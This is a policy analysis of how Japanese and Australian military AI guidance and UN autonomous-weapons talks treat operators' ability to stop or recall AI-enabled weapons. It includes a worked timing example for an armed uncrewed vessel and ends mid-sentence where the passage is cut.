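The earliest dated report on the policy's release appears to be Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026), published on 19 March. Cyber Daily presents several sentences from the policy as statements by the ADF. No minister appears to have launched the policy, and the Australian Department of Defence's website only restates the main obligations.

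*From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) describes an August podcast in which two senior officials, Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse, discussed Defence's approach to AI. They said that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions and that AI is a support tool. Experimental systems run on test ranges with "physical limiters". A limiter could be as simple as a tether, which would end a runaway test without anyone pressing a button. A tether would protect people on the range but would be impractical on a drone in combat.

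### What became of the Method

Australia's Department of Defence lists five related Australian documents in the policy, which do not include the Method. Defence had never formally adopted the Method, so it had nothing to withdraw, and the policy does not forbid teams from using the old checklist. It is unclear whether any still do. A 2026 article on the Australian Army's professional forum, The Cove, discusses Australian work that could contribute to rules for AI-assisted targeting. It mentions the MinAI proposal for weapons that recognise protected targets, but not the Method.

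The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024, which Defence lists as related reading, comes closer to the subject of stopping AI than Defence's policy does. Written for general use, the standard tells organisations to enable human control or intervention in an AI system. In *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, an Australian parliamentary committee considered this advice applicable to autonomous defence systems. If Defence had copied the advice into its policy, project teams would have had to provide some means of intervening, but listing the standard as related reading leaves it voluntary.

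### Accountable officers

The policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. Lawfulness means complying with Australian and international law, including the law of war and human rights law, at every stage of a system's life. As part of the lawfulness requirement, Australia's Department of Defence requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for what an AI system does.

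The role passes from one person to another, and staff must document each transfer. For example, a design authority might hold it while engineers develop a drone, and a capability manager might take over when the drone enters service. The officer can delegate authority down the chain of command but stays accountable. Nobody can transfer accountability to the technology.

This goes some way towards the accountability framework that Gaetjens and colleagues recommended after applying the Method to a command system. They wanted the framework to settle whether operators should always be able to override an AI system, which the policy does not address. Making an officer accountable does not settle this. If an armed drone starts following an ambulance at night, its Accountable Officer may be asleep in Canberra, and the operator has to call it off. However, an officer who expects to answer for the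 drone has a strong reason to ask for a recall command during development.

### Article 36 reviews in Australian practice

Under the policy, anyone studying, developing or buying an AI weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether it needs an Article 36 review and, if so, at which stages. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule, disclosed under a 2020–21 freedom of information request, requires a legal review of every new or "materially modified" weapon before it enters service.

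Colonel Damian Copeland, a legal director in the ADF, explains the usual legal review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers decide whether the item counts as a weapon, then look for a specific ban on it. They then check it against the general prohibitions on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, and may also apply national policy. They concentrate on the weapon's normal or expected use and leave commanders to judge whether each attack is lawful. A malfunction is neither normal nor expected, so reviewers could complete all these steps without asking how a crew would stop a faulty weapon.

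The ADF has since revised its internal review guide and added a "functional review" for new technology, which it planned to trial for 12 to 24 months from early 2024. In a functional review, lawyers and technical experts test whether software can perform its targeting tasks lawfully, using scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Copeland suggests that the review should also determine how much human control the weapon needs to be lawful.

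This is a much better opportunity to discover that a weapon has no stop function. The law requires attackers to call off an attack on the wrong target, so a scenario in which the supposed missile truck turns out to be a school bus would reveal that nobody can recall the drone. The reviewers could then insist on a recall command, or they could approve the drone only for use against warships far from the coast. That restriction might satisfy the law, but the drone would still have no stop function. Copeland expects some systems to be lawful in one situation and not in another, which makes such restrictions likely.

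The Australian Government backs these reviews with a promise, in *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025), not to deploy any capability that it cannot use lawfully. It also promotes legal reviews abroad, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting it has convened on the subject since 2023. However, the ADF's guide is internal, so a contractor cannot check whether it contains a question about stopping.

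A drone that passes its review in January may be running a retrained model by June. The policy provides for reviews "as required" throughout a system's life. The Cove's article is more specific about software that advises on targets, proposing a new review whenever the underlying model changes. The internal rule on modified weapons might already require this, but only if the lawyers agree that retraining is a material modification and that a program giving advice is a weapon.

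### Five principles, none of them "governable"

The second obligation consists of five principles:

- Accountable: staff use informed judgment and care, and Defence can attribute every outcome to an identifiable official.
- Bias and harm mitigation: the design makes it possible to detect, correct and mitigate unintended bias and unintentional harm, where people can reasonably anticipate them.
- Explainable: people can trace how inputs lead to outputs, and the technology can "meaningfully accommodate" interaction with them.
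- Human-centric: staff consider the planned, likely and potential effects on people.
- Reliable and secure: the technology performs reliably in well-defined uses and withstands change or interference, with "mitigations and provisions for the risk of failure".

Australia's Department of Defence based the principles partly on the Australian government's civilian AI policy and ethics framework. Four of them closely resemble the "responsible", "equitable", "traceable" and "reliable" principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Pentagon's fifth principle, "governable", includes disengaging and deactivating systems. Australia has no equivalent principle, and its fifth is "human-centric".

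The phrase about the risk of failure has the form of a design requirement, because it applies to the technology itself and uses the word "must", but it is much less definite about what is required. A provision for the failure of a drone's camera could be a command to break off the attack or, as under the Method's topic of resilience, a second camera. The second camera fits better with the rest of the sentence, which is about performing reliably and withstanding interference.

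The principle on harm provides a stronger argument for a stop function. It requires engineers to design AI so that people can correct unintentional harm. Because nobody can correct a death, a weapon's mistake has to be corrected before impact. A drone diving on the wrong truck, for example, would have to break off. A reviewer could use this point to object strongly to a drone that circles for hours and cannot be called back.

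The team could still answer that the principle deals with harm and bias together, and engineers usually correct bias by retraining the software, not by interrupting it. Elsewhere in the policy, Accountable Officers must monitor how the *risks* of harm are corrected, and correcting a risk can wait for the next update. The principle also covers only harm that people can reasonably anticipate. This limit is fair to designers, who shouldn't be blamed for freak accidents, but a stop function is most valuable when harm is unforeseen, because no one has prepared another safeguard.

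Decommissioning is the policy's only term for ending a system's operation, and it means retiring the system. Defence would normally plan this well in advance, for example when a new drone replaces an old one, and would not expect to use the old drone again. A crew deactivating faulty recognition software needs it off within seconds and may want it back the next morning. Nor does the policy contain instructions for decommissioning. It only lists decommissioning among the stages at which the obligations apply. (Defence might decommission a system early after repeated failures, which would protect later crews but not the one that had to deal with the first failure.)

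### Control measures and control models

The third obligation requires Defence to match its precautions to the likely and potential consequences of using a system. These "control measures" include testing, training, procedures, reporting and reviews after an incident. An Accountable Officer could reasonably add a stop function to a weapon but not to translation software, but the policy sets no level of risk at which a stop function becomes compulsory.

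Control models are more relevant to what happens during an attack. A control model describes how people and an AI system interact, and how people exercise control "throughout a system's operations". The Accountable Officer must ensure that each system has an appropriate one. Australia's Department of Defence lists humans in or on the loop, human-machine teaming and machine-machine teaming as examples. A person on the loop can halt the machine. But the policy does not define either kind of teaming, and machines that coordinate with one another may give a person very few chances to interrupt them.

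The control models for two Australian projects could be very different. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the parliamentary committee that the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft, always has a person in control, either on the ground or in another aircraft. That person can presumably order it to break off. The Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine designed to travel long distances and strike targets, may be out of contact for much of a mission because radio barely penetrates seawater. Its control model could truthfully describe human control as setting limits before the submarine leaves port. An Accountable Officer could consider both models appropriate, although only the Ghost Bat's would let someone intervene at any moment.

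The policy makes it harder to overlook a missing stop function. Accountable Officers must document and accept a system's risks and limitations, and they must tell their successors about the limitations of its control model before handing it over. If nobody can recall a drone after launch, an officer who writes the handover note honestly has to mention it. This is like a weak review criterion, because the officer may sign the note and go ahead. The policy does not provide for a successor who reads the note and objects.

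### Whether the Political Declaration comes with the policy

Defence states that the policy settings "implement Australia's commitments" under the Political Declaration. Paragraph J of the Declaration calls for safeguards against failures, and gives disengaging or deactivating a system as examples. Whether the policy settings also call for these safeguards depends largely on what Defence means by "implement".

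A reviewer who wants a stop function can argue that officials have to honour the whole commitment. According to Australia's Department of Defence, ministers presented joining the Declaration in 2023 as Australia "strengthening its commitment" to safe and responsible AI. The endorsing states promised to carry out the measures, and Defence has now repeated that promise in a policy that binds its staff. Because the policy gives no examples of "provisions for the risk of failure", the reviewer can reasonably look for them in the Declaration. On this reading, a team proposing an armed drone without a stop function should at least have to justify the omission.

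A contractor's lawyer would reply that the policy settings already implement the Declaration. On this view, Defence considered what the Declaration required and produced five principles and a system of controls, and a project that satisfies those has done enough. Japan's R&D guideline reprints paragraph J, but the Australian policy only links to the Declaration. Its sentence about implementing the Declaration gets the title slightly wrong, which gives little reason to think the drafters expected anyone to apply the document paragraph by paragraph. The policy also has no checklist or review question that would direct a team to paragraph J.

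The lawyer's reading fits the text better. Even if the reviewer were right, little would change, because a team could satisfy paragraph J without a stop function. The reference to the Declaration gives officials a good reason to ask about stopping, but it does not determine which answers they must reject.

### The Australian Signals Directorate

The policy does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, which follows its own January 2023 framework. In that framework, the agency promises human oversight and control of AI and human involvement in significant or difficult decisions, but its principles do not mention stopping or switching off a system (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). The agency also conducts offensive cyber operations in support of the armed forces. If it used AI to attack an enemy's network and the software began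 to spread to a hospital's computers, this framework would apply, not the policy settings.

### Implementation, expert reaction and parliamentary scrutiny

Defence plans to meet its new obligations by adjusting existing governance or creating new mechanisms "as needed". Its AI centre, established in 2024, is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. No implementing instructions appear to be public as of early December 2026.

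The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) mainly criticises the policy for lacking detail, describing it as more like a statement of intent. Britain, by comparison, has appointed responsible AI officers in each part of its defence ministry. The article also objects that Defence relies on testing without explaining how it will test military AI, which can behave unpredictably in the field. The lack of detail affects stopping too, because a team that fits a halt command has no published standard for how fast it must work, or whether it must work when an enemy is jamming the radio.

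The Cove's article describes the same gap from a commander's point of view. An ally's AI recommends a target at 2.47 a.m., and the Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. Australia's published targeting doctrine contains no standard for this situation, and Defence is still reviewing the doctrine. The article suggests five procedures that units could try in the meantime:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the AI's confidence, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each.
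- Staff flag recommendations based on doubtful data.
- A second person has to authorise strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer works through five questions with the commander.
- The unit reviews each AI-assisted strike afterwards.

These are sensible ways to prevent a bad strike or learn from one, but none would help a commander who discovered the mistake while the weapon was in the air. Four take effect before the commander gives permission, and the fifth takes effect after the strike.

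In The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), the analyst Aina Turillazzi calls for thresholds at which AI-assisted decision systems must wait for human review, so that a crisis, over Taiwan for example, doesn't escalate faster than diplomats can respond. The thresholds would work as an automatic stop on advice, so they could delay the decision to send a drone but wouldn't give anyone a way to call it back.

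Not all the critics want tighter rules. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* supports the policy's risk-based approach but questions how its traceability and accountability duties will work in practice for electronic warfare (EW), which includes jamming enemy radar and radio.

In the Australian Parliament's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2023–24* (2026), published in January, shortly before the policy came out, a committee recommended that the government make sure its rules for Defence's use of autonomous systems are "fit for purpose" and take proper account of the law of war. The committee had received only "limited evidence" on how Defence ensures that it complies with international policy, but was satisfied that the ADF was complying. The policy is probably not a response to this recommendation, because its copyright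 line is dated 2025 and it mentions the inquiry's themes but not its findings. The government does not appear to have published a response as of early December 2026.

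## What Japan and Australia told the UN weapons talks about stopping autonomous weapons

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Japan and Australia have given more support to weapons that shut themselves down than to an off switch for the operator. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its parties decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Japan took the legal and policy requirements in its R&D guideline, A-1 and A-2, from a paper it wrote for the talks, and Australia's Method reproduces the nine stages of control from another paper.

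### Australia's System of Control

Australia presented its System of Control to the expert group in 2019. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) explains that the system is a series of controls on a weapon from design to retirement, so an operator watching the weapon in flight is only one of them.

The first stage is the legal and policy framework. The second is design and development, the third is testing and review, and the fourth is acceptance into service, with training and certification. The fifth is the selection of weapons before a deployment, the sixth is the parameters for their use, and the seventh is further certification and training. The eighth covers strategic and military controls on the use of force, and the ninth is an evaluation afterwards.

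None of the nine stages is devoted to aborting an attack or recalling a weapon. Engineers could add an abort command during design, and testers could check that it works. The parameters for use could confine an armed drone to one valley for one hour, but those limits would not stop it from targeting the wrong truck after ten minutes. An order to call off a strike would fit best in the eighth stage, provided the weapon could receive it.

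The expert group's 2018 report was more explicit about stopping a weapon. It listed six points at which people interact with a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after use. The fifth is called "use and abort". Australia's list, which came a year later, is longer but has no stage of that name.

There is a reasonable case for Australia's approach, since a well-tested weapon with tight limits should need aborting less often, and an abort command is a poor substitute for testing. But some faults will get through eight stages of control, and somebody will have to deal with them while the weapon is moving. Opinio Juris points out that such a structure also needs a legal standard that performance metrics can measure. For an abort command, that standard might be the longest acceptable delay between the order and the halt.

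### The joint proposals of 2022 and 2023

Australia and Japan later made two proposals with Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first was *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The second, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), has the form of a treaty, but the six states specify in Article 7 that it creates no legal obligation.

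| Proposal | What the clause covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, paragraph 35 | Limiting a weapon's duration, area and scale of operation, for example by self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Measures against unintended attacks "can include" this |
| 2023, Article 1 | The same limits and mechanisms | Measures during development "should include" considering such features |
| 2023, Article 5 | Monitoring the weapon while it operates | Precautions "may include" this |
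| 2023, Article 6 | Readily understandable interfaces and controls | States "should" provide them |
| 2023, Annex III | Intervening in the operation of a weapon | Human responsibility "could extend" to this where possible or feasible |

The three mechanisms in the first two rows also appear in the law on landmines. A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up, a self-neutralising mechanism makes it unable to work, and self-deactivation happens when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. All three work automatically, and engineers usually fit them to limit how long a weapon stays dangerous.

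These shutdown mechanisms therefore offer little protection against an AI system that goes wrong. Suppose a drone can hunt for missile trucks for two hours before it shuts itself down, and after 20 minutes its software starts to misidentify buses as missile trucks. Even if the shutdown works as designed, the drone will endanger every bus in the area for another 100 minutes. Engineers could also have a fault detector or a radio command trigger the shutdown, but neither proposal includes this.

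Developers need only consider the features to follow the 2023 article, although its wording looks firmer than that of 2022 because "should" has replaced "can". A team could discuss a self-destruct mechanism at one meeting, reject it as too heavy and still have followed the article. The 2022 proposal, which had six sponsors, has an advantage here because it states that a legal review can advise on practical measures, including the paragraph 35 measures against unintended attacks. This gives a reviewer a reason to recommend self-deactivation for a particular weapon, but no duty to insist on it.

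Operators do less well than automatic mechanisms in both proposals. The 2023 articles deal with weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that *can* act without intervention may still have a recall command, so the definition does not rule one out. But none of the seven articles mentions such a command. Under Article 5, a commander might monitor the weapon, see it turn towards a hospital, and have no way to act on what the screen shows. (The "controls" in Article 6 could include an abort button. They could equally be the controls for entering a target.)

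The 2023 articles mention intervention only in an annex, where the six states compiled conclusions that the whole expert group had already reached. The sentence on intervention dates from 2018, and the phrase "to the extent possible or feasible" and the word "could" both weaken it. The annex also contains the list with "use and abort". The six states drew on other parts of the same 2018 report for their 2022 proposal but left this sentence out. They did not turn intervention into an article in 2023, but they did not reject the idea either, since they presented the articles as building on the annexed conclusions.

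### Japan's 2024 working paper

In May 2024, Japan sent the UN a working paper with its views on autonomous weapons (Japan, 2024). Japan wants states to prohibit both weapons that nobody can use in accordance with the law of war and lethal autonomous weapons that operate without any human involvement. These prohibitions became requirements A-1 and A-2.

The paper's next paragraph is about weapons that remain legal. Japan considers it "particularly important" to limit their targets, duration, area and scale of operation "through self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization mechanisms, etc." This is stronger than anything in the joint proposals, where the same mechanisms are options or matters to consider. It still doesn't require these mechanisms in every weapon, since "etc." allows other ways to set the limits.

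The questions in the defence ministry's R&D guideline do not repeat this paragraph. A reviewer could count a self-destruct device as a "safety mechanism" under requirement B-6, but would not know that Japan had singled out such devices a year earlier without having read the working paper.

Japan writes that people have to be involved so that they can "prevent or correct errors, malfunctions, and out-of-control behavior". Correcting an out-of-control weapon seems to require stopping it first, but a team could concentrate on prevention instead, since the phrase is "prevent or correct". Japan describes the most important aspect of human involvement as making sure that commanders and operators can operate weapons as they intend. It adds that what counts as meaningful involvement may vary with the weapon and the situation.

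The passage on reducing risk is similar. In it, Japan acknowledges that a loss of control can lead to attacks on civilians and recommends less biased software, monitoring of systems that keep learning, training, and "safeguards to avoid unintended consequences", but gives no example of a safeguard. Japan does not mention an operator stopping a weapon after activation anywhere in the paper.

Japan also says that when it develops equipment with AI, it will reduce bias, make systems transparent and verifiable, test them rigorously and train the people who use them. These measures closely resemble parts of requirement B in the guideline that followed, but they do not include the self-deactivation that Japan recommended to other states three pages earlier.

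One reason may be that Japan wanted to keep talks on lethal autonomous weapons separate from talks on the responsible military use of AI. It argues for this in the paper because AI has many legal uses outside such weapons. The Political Declaration, with its example of disengaging or deactivating a system, belongs to the talks on responsible use. The R&D guideline covers both subjects, but the ministry based its requirements on the weapons paper and reproduced the Declaration only as background. It could easily have overlooked an operator's stop function as a result.

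### From the 2025 draft to the consensus of September 2026

The expert group's own draft came closer to an operator's stop function. Under the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" one of the three automatic mechanisms. This is one of several measures for ensuring human judgement and control, so "deactivated" presumably means that a person switches the weapon off.

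"Should" makes this a recommendation, though a later paragraph adds that states "must" take the measures into account in design, development and use. The "and/or" is a greater weakness, because a state could follow the recommendation by fitting a self-destruct timer without giving the operator a switch. The draft also leaves out disengagement, the safer way to stop an armed drone above a town.

At the group's last session in 2026, both countries welcomed the chair's revised text. On 3 September Australia called itself "broadly supportive" and considered the text a firm basis for consensus, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Japan also called itself "broadly supportive", and joined Australia and South Korea in asking delegations to propose only changes needed for consensus. Neither Japan nor Australia mentioned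 deactivation in these short statements. The chair had reserved the most contested paragraphs for an informal meeting that evening. Australia said the role of the human would come up there and promised further comments, which do not appear to be public.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), states should ensure, as far as possible, that autonomous weapons can be stopped or neutralised. The December draft did not include the qualifier "as far as possible". The qualifier is realistic for a submarine out of radio contact, but it also gives contractors an argument for omitting a recall command whenever one would be expensive or an enemy might jam it.

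At a preparatory meeting later that month, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria did not name the delegations or link the complaint to deactivation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also concluded that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

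According to 日本時事新聞, the report's description of an autonomous weapon excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. The recommendation on stopping would therefore probably not apply if a soldier chose a warship to attack and when to send a drone against it, even if the drone later turned towards a hospital ship.

For weapons the description covers, it may be unclear what someone would have to switch off. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the description extends to loose networks in which one machine finds a target, another confirms it and a third attacks, and that the machines may swap roles as circumstances change. Switching off a drone that made a mistake would not stop a missile that another part of the network had already launched.

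The consensus was also weak. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined it on the understanding that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. That is compatible with a stop function, since an operator can have the means to stop a weapon without steering it all the time. But a state that reads the whole text this way is unlikely to treat the words on stopping as an obligation.

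### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties endorsed the group's text at their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 20 November, but did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) sums up the result in its title. The expert group will write an instrument based on the September text. In 2028 it is due to report and recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Its next session begins on 1 March 2027.

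The United States had argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise easily and apply at once. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, wanted a protocol within a year. Japan's 2024 paper puts Japan closer to the American position, because it called for "effective rules" but did not ask for them to be legally binding. 日本時事新聞 could not find a published Japanese statement from the conference. Three weeks before the conference, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the treaty's parties to move to negotiations. Five states voted against it, including the United States but not Japan or Australia.

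### Support abroad for functions missing at home

At the UN talks, Japan and Australia twice proposed self-deactivation, an automatic stop, as a feature worth considering, and Japan then recommended it in its own name. Neither country's published guidance for its own defence projects uses the term.

Their support for an operator's stop function is weaker. Before September 2026, it consisted mainly of an annex to the joint articles. Since then, both governments have been part of a consensus that autonomous weapons should be stoppable as far as possible. Accepting a text shows less support than proposing it, and either government may have accepted the wording on stopping to get the rest of the report agreed. Still, neither blocked the report, as any party could have done.

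The UN talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, whereas the Japanese and Australian guidance covers AI in general. This difference explains why neither country requires a self-destruct mechanism in non-weapon systems such as logistics software, but not why Japan's technical review, which covers only weapons, omits the requirement.

Japan's preference for rules that are effective but not binding makes the omission harder to defend. A treaty would oblige a government to act whatever its internal guidelines contained. A non-binding rule reaches an engineer only if a ministry puts it into the instructions the engineer must follow. In 2022 the six states declared that they intended to implement their good practices, "as appropriate", in their national systems. Australia's policy settings and Japan's R&D guideline both came out before the September consensus, so neither could have reflected it.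 But both came out after the joint proposals, and Japan's ministry had the working paper at hand when it wrote requirement A. The ministry could still add self-deactivation to requirement B-6 by copying a phrase from the same page.

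## One armed uncrewed vessel under both countries' guidance

A project team could follow either country's guidance on military AI and still build an armed vessel that its operator cannot stop in time. The vessel in the example below, its ranges and its operator's reaction times are imaginary, but both countries have programmes that could produce a similar vessel.

### The Japanese and Australian programmes

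Japan is researching an uncrewed vessel to support its warships in combat. It would carry surveillance equipment, anti-ship missiles or other modules, depending on the mission. In an August 2023 evaluation, Japan's Ministry of Defense estimated that the research prototype would cost about 24.5 billion yen. The ministry planned to build it between fiscal 2024 and 2027 and test it from fiscal 2026 to 2030. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is designing and building the vessel, which will displace about 300 tonnes (Shephard Media, *Japanese navy bets on autonomous technology for the future*, 2025). An official said it would also carry torpedoes, a camera and a radar (Majumdar, *DSEI Japan 2025*, 2025).

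The vessel will be able to sail by itself or under remote control from a station on shore. Naval News' *Here are Some of the Future Naval Systems Japan is Working On* describes the remote control as working by satellite. Japan's Ministry of Defense wants several of these vessels to operate together and share navigation data. It also wants a vessel to dive when it detects an approaching threat, wait, and surface safely. The evaluation mentions handling breakdowns only as part of automatic navigation in rough weather, and it doesn't mention halting an attack. Japan is working separately on letting one controller run many machines. Bell (2026), in *MHI scores POC multi-drone contract*, reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has won a contract to demonstrate simultaneous control of several drones.

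Australia's nearest equivalent is the Large Optionally Crewed Surface Vessel, which would carry missiles alongside crewed warships. The Australian Department of Defence's *Focus on maritime strength* (2026) still listed it among the navy's planned ships in April, but it may be a long way off. Naval News' *Australian Defence Strategy 2026 Spends Big On Submarines, Frigates* (2026) describes its ten-year budget, which has fallen from as much as A$500 million to A$300 million, as a placeholder and reports that the future of the American programme it was modelled on is uncertain.

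The Bluebottle, a much smaller surveillance vessel, is already in service. Australia ordered 40 more in March 2026, which will bring the fleet to 55, according to Defence Ministers' *Albanese Government invests $176 million in new fleet of Australian-made uncrewed vessels* (2026). Greene reports in *Ocius Bluebottle* that these vessels could eventually carry lethal payloads. In October the government announced that it was fitting payloads to the Bluebottle and to two types of uncrewed submarine. Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) gives sea mines and aerial drones as examples of these payloads but doesn't specify which craft would carry them.

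### Fifty seconds to stop an attack

Suppose one operator on shore supervises five armed vessels. The recognition software on one of them detects a rescue boat 4 kilometres away, wrongly marks it as hostile and alerts the operator. The two vessels are closing at 20 metres a second, and the armed one will fire when they are 3 kilometres apart. The operator therefore has 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 seconds to stop the attack.

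The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 20 to assess the contact and 5 to send an order to hold fire. That makes 35 seconds, which leaves 15 to spare. But if the operator has to assess an alarm from another vessel first, the total rises to 55 seconds and the order comes too late.

| Situation | Time until the order takes effect | Distance to the rescue boat by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
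| One alarm | 35 seconds | 3.3 km | The vessel holds its fire |
| One other alarm to assess first | 55 seconds | 2.9 km | The vessel fired 5 seconds earlier |
| Two other alarms to assess first | 75 seconds | 2.5 km | The vessel fired 25 seconds earlier |
| No radio link | The order never arrives | | The vessel fires |

The order in this example disengages the vessel from one attack. Deactivating the whole vessel would also save the rescue boat, but it would leave a large hull drifting in the boat's path.

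An order that is five seconds late might still save the rescue boat if the missile itself could receive it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 10 seconds to cover 3 kilometres, so it would be about halfway there when the order arrived. Engineers would have to give the missile its own radio link and a way to turn aside.

A simpler remedy for the second row of the table would be for the vessel to wait to fire until the contact was 2.8 kilometres away. The operator would then have 60 seconds, enough to deal with one other alarm. Each further alarm would take another 20 seconds, during which the contact would travel 400 metres. The drawback is that a real attacker would get closer before the vessel fired.

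No firing range solves the problem of a lost link, because an enemy may jam the radio. A vessel that dives to escape a threat, as Japan's is supposed to, may also surface and detect a contact before it re-establishes communication with the shore.

### How quickly operators intervene

The best available figure for reaction times comes from a study of self-driving cars. Researchers at Coventry University had experienced drivers in a simulated control room watch three to nine cars on screens and decide whether a standby driver should step in. The participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*.

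That is much faster than the 30 seconds allowed for noticing and assessing in the example. With 13 seconds for each alarm and 5 for the order, an operator could deal with two other alarms first and still stop the attack after 44 seconds. A third would bring the total to 57 seconds. On these figures, the vessel would have problems less often.

A naval operator may need more time than the Coventry participants, who only had to say that something looked wrong and could call the standby driver needlessly with little consequence. The naval operator has to decide whether a blurred shape 4 kilometres away is a rescue boat or an attack craft, and could lose a ship by getting it wrong. Trained operators might be quicker than the participants, who had little experience of monitoring. But a safety limit based on the average would be too short for slower responses. None of this research involved armed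 vessels, so a navy would have to time its own operators.

Performance in the Coventry study held steady with five to seven cars and fell considerably with nine. With only three, some participants intervened too often, and Highways News suggests they may have been over-alert. On an armed vessel, an unnecessary intervention could prevent it from firing during a real attack. Better screens may help. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a study of people monitoring automated vehicles remotely, found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

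About once every ten minutes in that study, each vehicle produced an event meant to tempt the participant to intervene. If the armed vessels raised alarms at the same rate, the other four would occupy the operator for 4 × 20 = 80 seconds in every ten minutes. There would therefore be about a 13 per cent chance that the operator was busy when the alarm about the rescue boat arrived. With nine vessels instead of five, the chance would be 27 per cent. Not every such delay would be fatal, because the operator has 15 seconds to spare. The real risk is probably higher, since alarms at sea tend to come together. A fog bank or a group of fast boats could set off alarms on all five vessels at once.

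The evidence suggests that operators cannot assess two alarms at the same time. Aerospace America describes NASA simulations in which people supervising several aircraft could focus on only one issue at a time. Operators also have to find the right vehicle on the screen before they can assess anything. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) used the time pilots' eyes took to locate a drone as its main measure of how well the pilots were keeping track of the situation.

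### What an automatic cut-off would change

Engineers could program the vessel to hold its fire if the operator has not answered an alarm, or if the radio link has been down for five seconds. The rescue boat would then survive in every row of the table. Without this cut-off, the vessel goes ahead and fires if the operator does not respond.

Now suppose the contact really is hostile, a fast boat packed with explosives. If the link works, an operator with one other alarm to assess confirms the target after 55 seconds, and the cut-off delays the vessel's fire by only 5 seconds. But if the enemy has jammed the link, nobody can release the weapons, and the vessel does not fire during the 150 seconds the boat takes to cover the last 3 kilometres. A missile fired from the same distance would arrive in about 10 seconds.

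An enemy who learned that a lost link triggers the cut-off would have good reason to jam the link before attacking, so a lost link is a sign that an attack may be real. Suppose the vessels patrol a shipping lane where only 10 of every 100 contacts that the software marks as hostile are real attackers. The enemy jams the link in 8 of those 10 attacks, and the link fails by chance in 9 of the 90 false alarms. The cut-off would then operate 17 times, sparing 9 harmless boats but leaving the vessels defenceless against 8 real attackers. It would be wrong in nearly half the cases where it operated, although only a tenth of all marked contacts were hostile.

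This could still be a worthwhile trade-off, because the 9 harmless boats have people on board and the vessel does not. If it sank, its owner would lose money and missiles. The trade-off is different if the vessel is protecting a crewed destroyer or carries a crew itself, as Australia's optionally crewed design might. Sailors on board could stop an attack without a radio link, but a cut-off that triggered at the wrong moment could get them killed. Engineers might therefore let commanders turn the cut-off on for uncrewed patrols and off when people are aboard.

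Japan's vessel could also hold fire and dive when the cut-off operated, which would protect it from some attacks without endangering a rescue boat.

### The vessel in Japan's reviews

The vessel is easy to classify under Japan's R&D guideline. Its software's output determines whether a missile is launched. Because that output affects a destructive function, the project goes to the legal and policy review.

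The real programme's interchangeable modules could complicate this. If a team developed the recognition software for a surveillance module first, it could argue that the equipment was low-risk because its output went only to a screen. The project office would then check its own work. If the navy added missiles after the research had ended, the guideline would not provide for another review. Reviewers could avoid this by classifying the vessel according to the most dangerous module it is meant to carry.

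In the legal and policy review, the question about precautions covers the whole period up to the attack. The team could answer that an operator on shore watches every contact and can order the vessel to hold fire, which would also show that the vessel does not operate without human involvement. A reviewer might ask how long the order takes, but the project is still only a concept, and the team may not yet have settled the firing range or the number of vessels per operator. Nobody can calculate the time without those figures.

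The timing problem should come up in the technical review, under the first question in B-1, which is whether the design allows operator control with appropriate timing. A good reviewer would ask for the time available and the time needed with one alarm, with several alarms and with no link. The best time to ask is before design approval, when the firing range can still be changed on paper. Before testing begins, the reviewer could also ask for a timed trial in which several vessels raise alarms at once.

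The first of these moments may have passed for the real vessel. Majumdar reports that it was at the design stage in May 2025, a month before the guideline came out. The tests are due to start this fiscal year.

A team could even pass with a design that raises an alarm but has no order to hold fire. Its answers might look like this:

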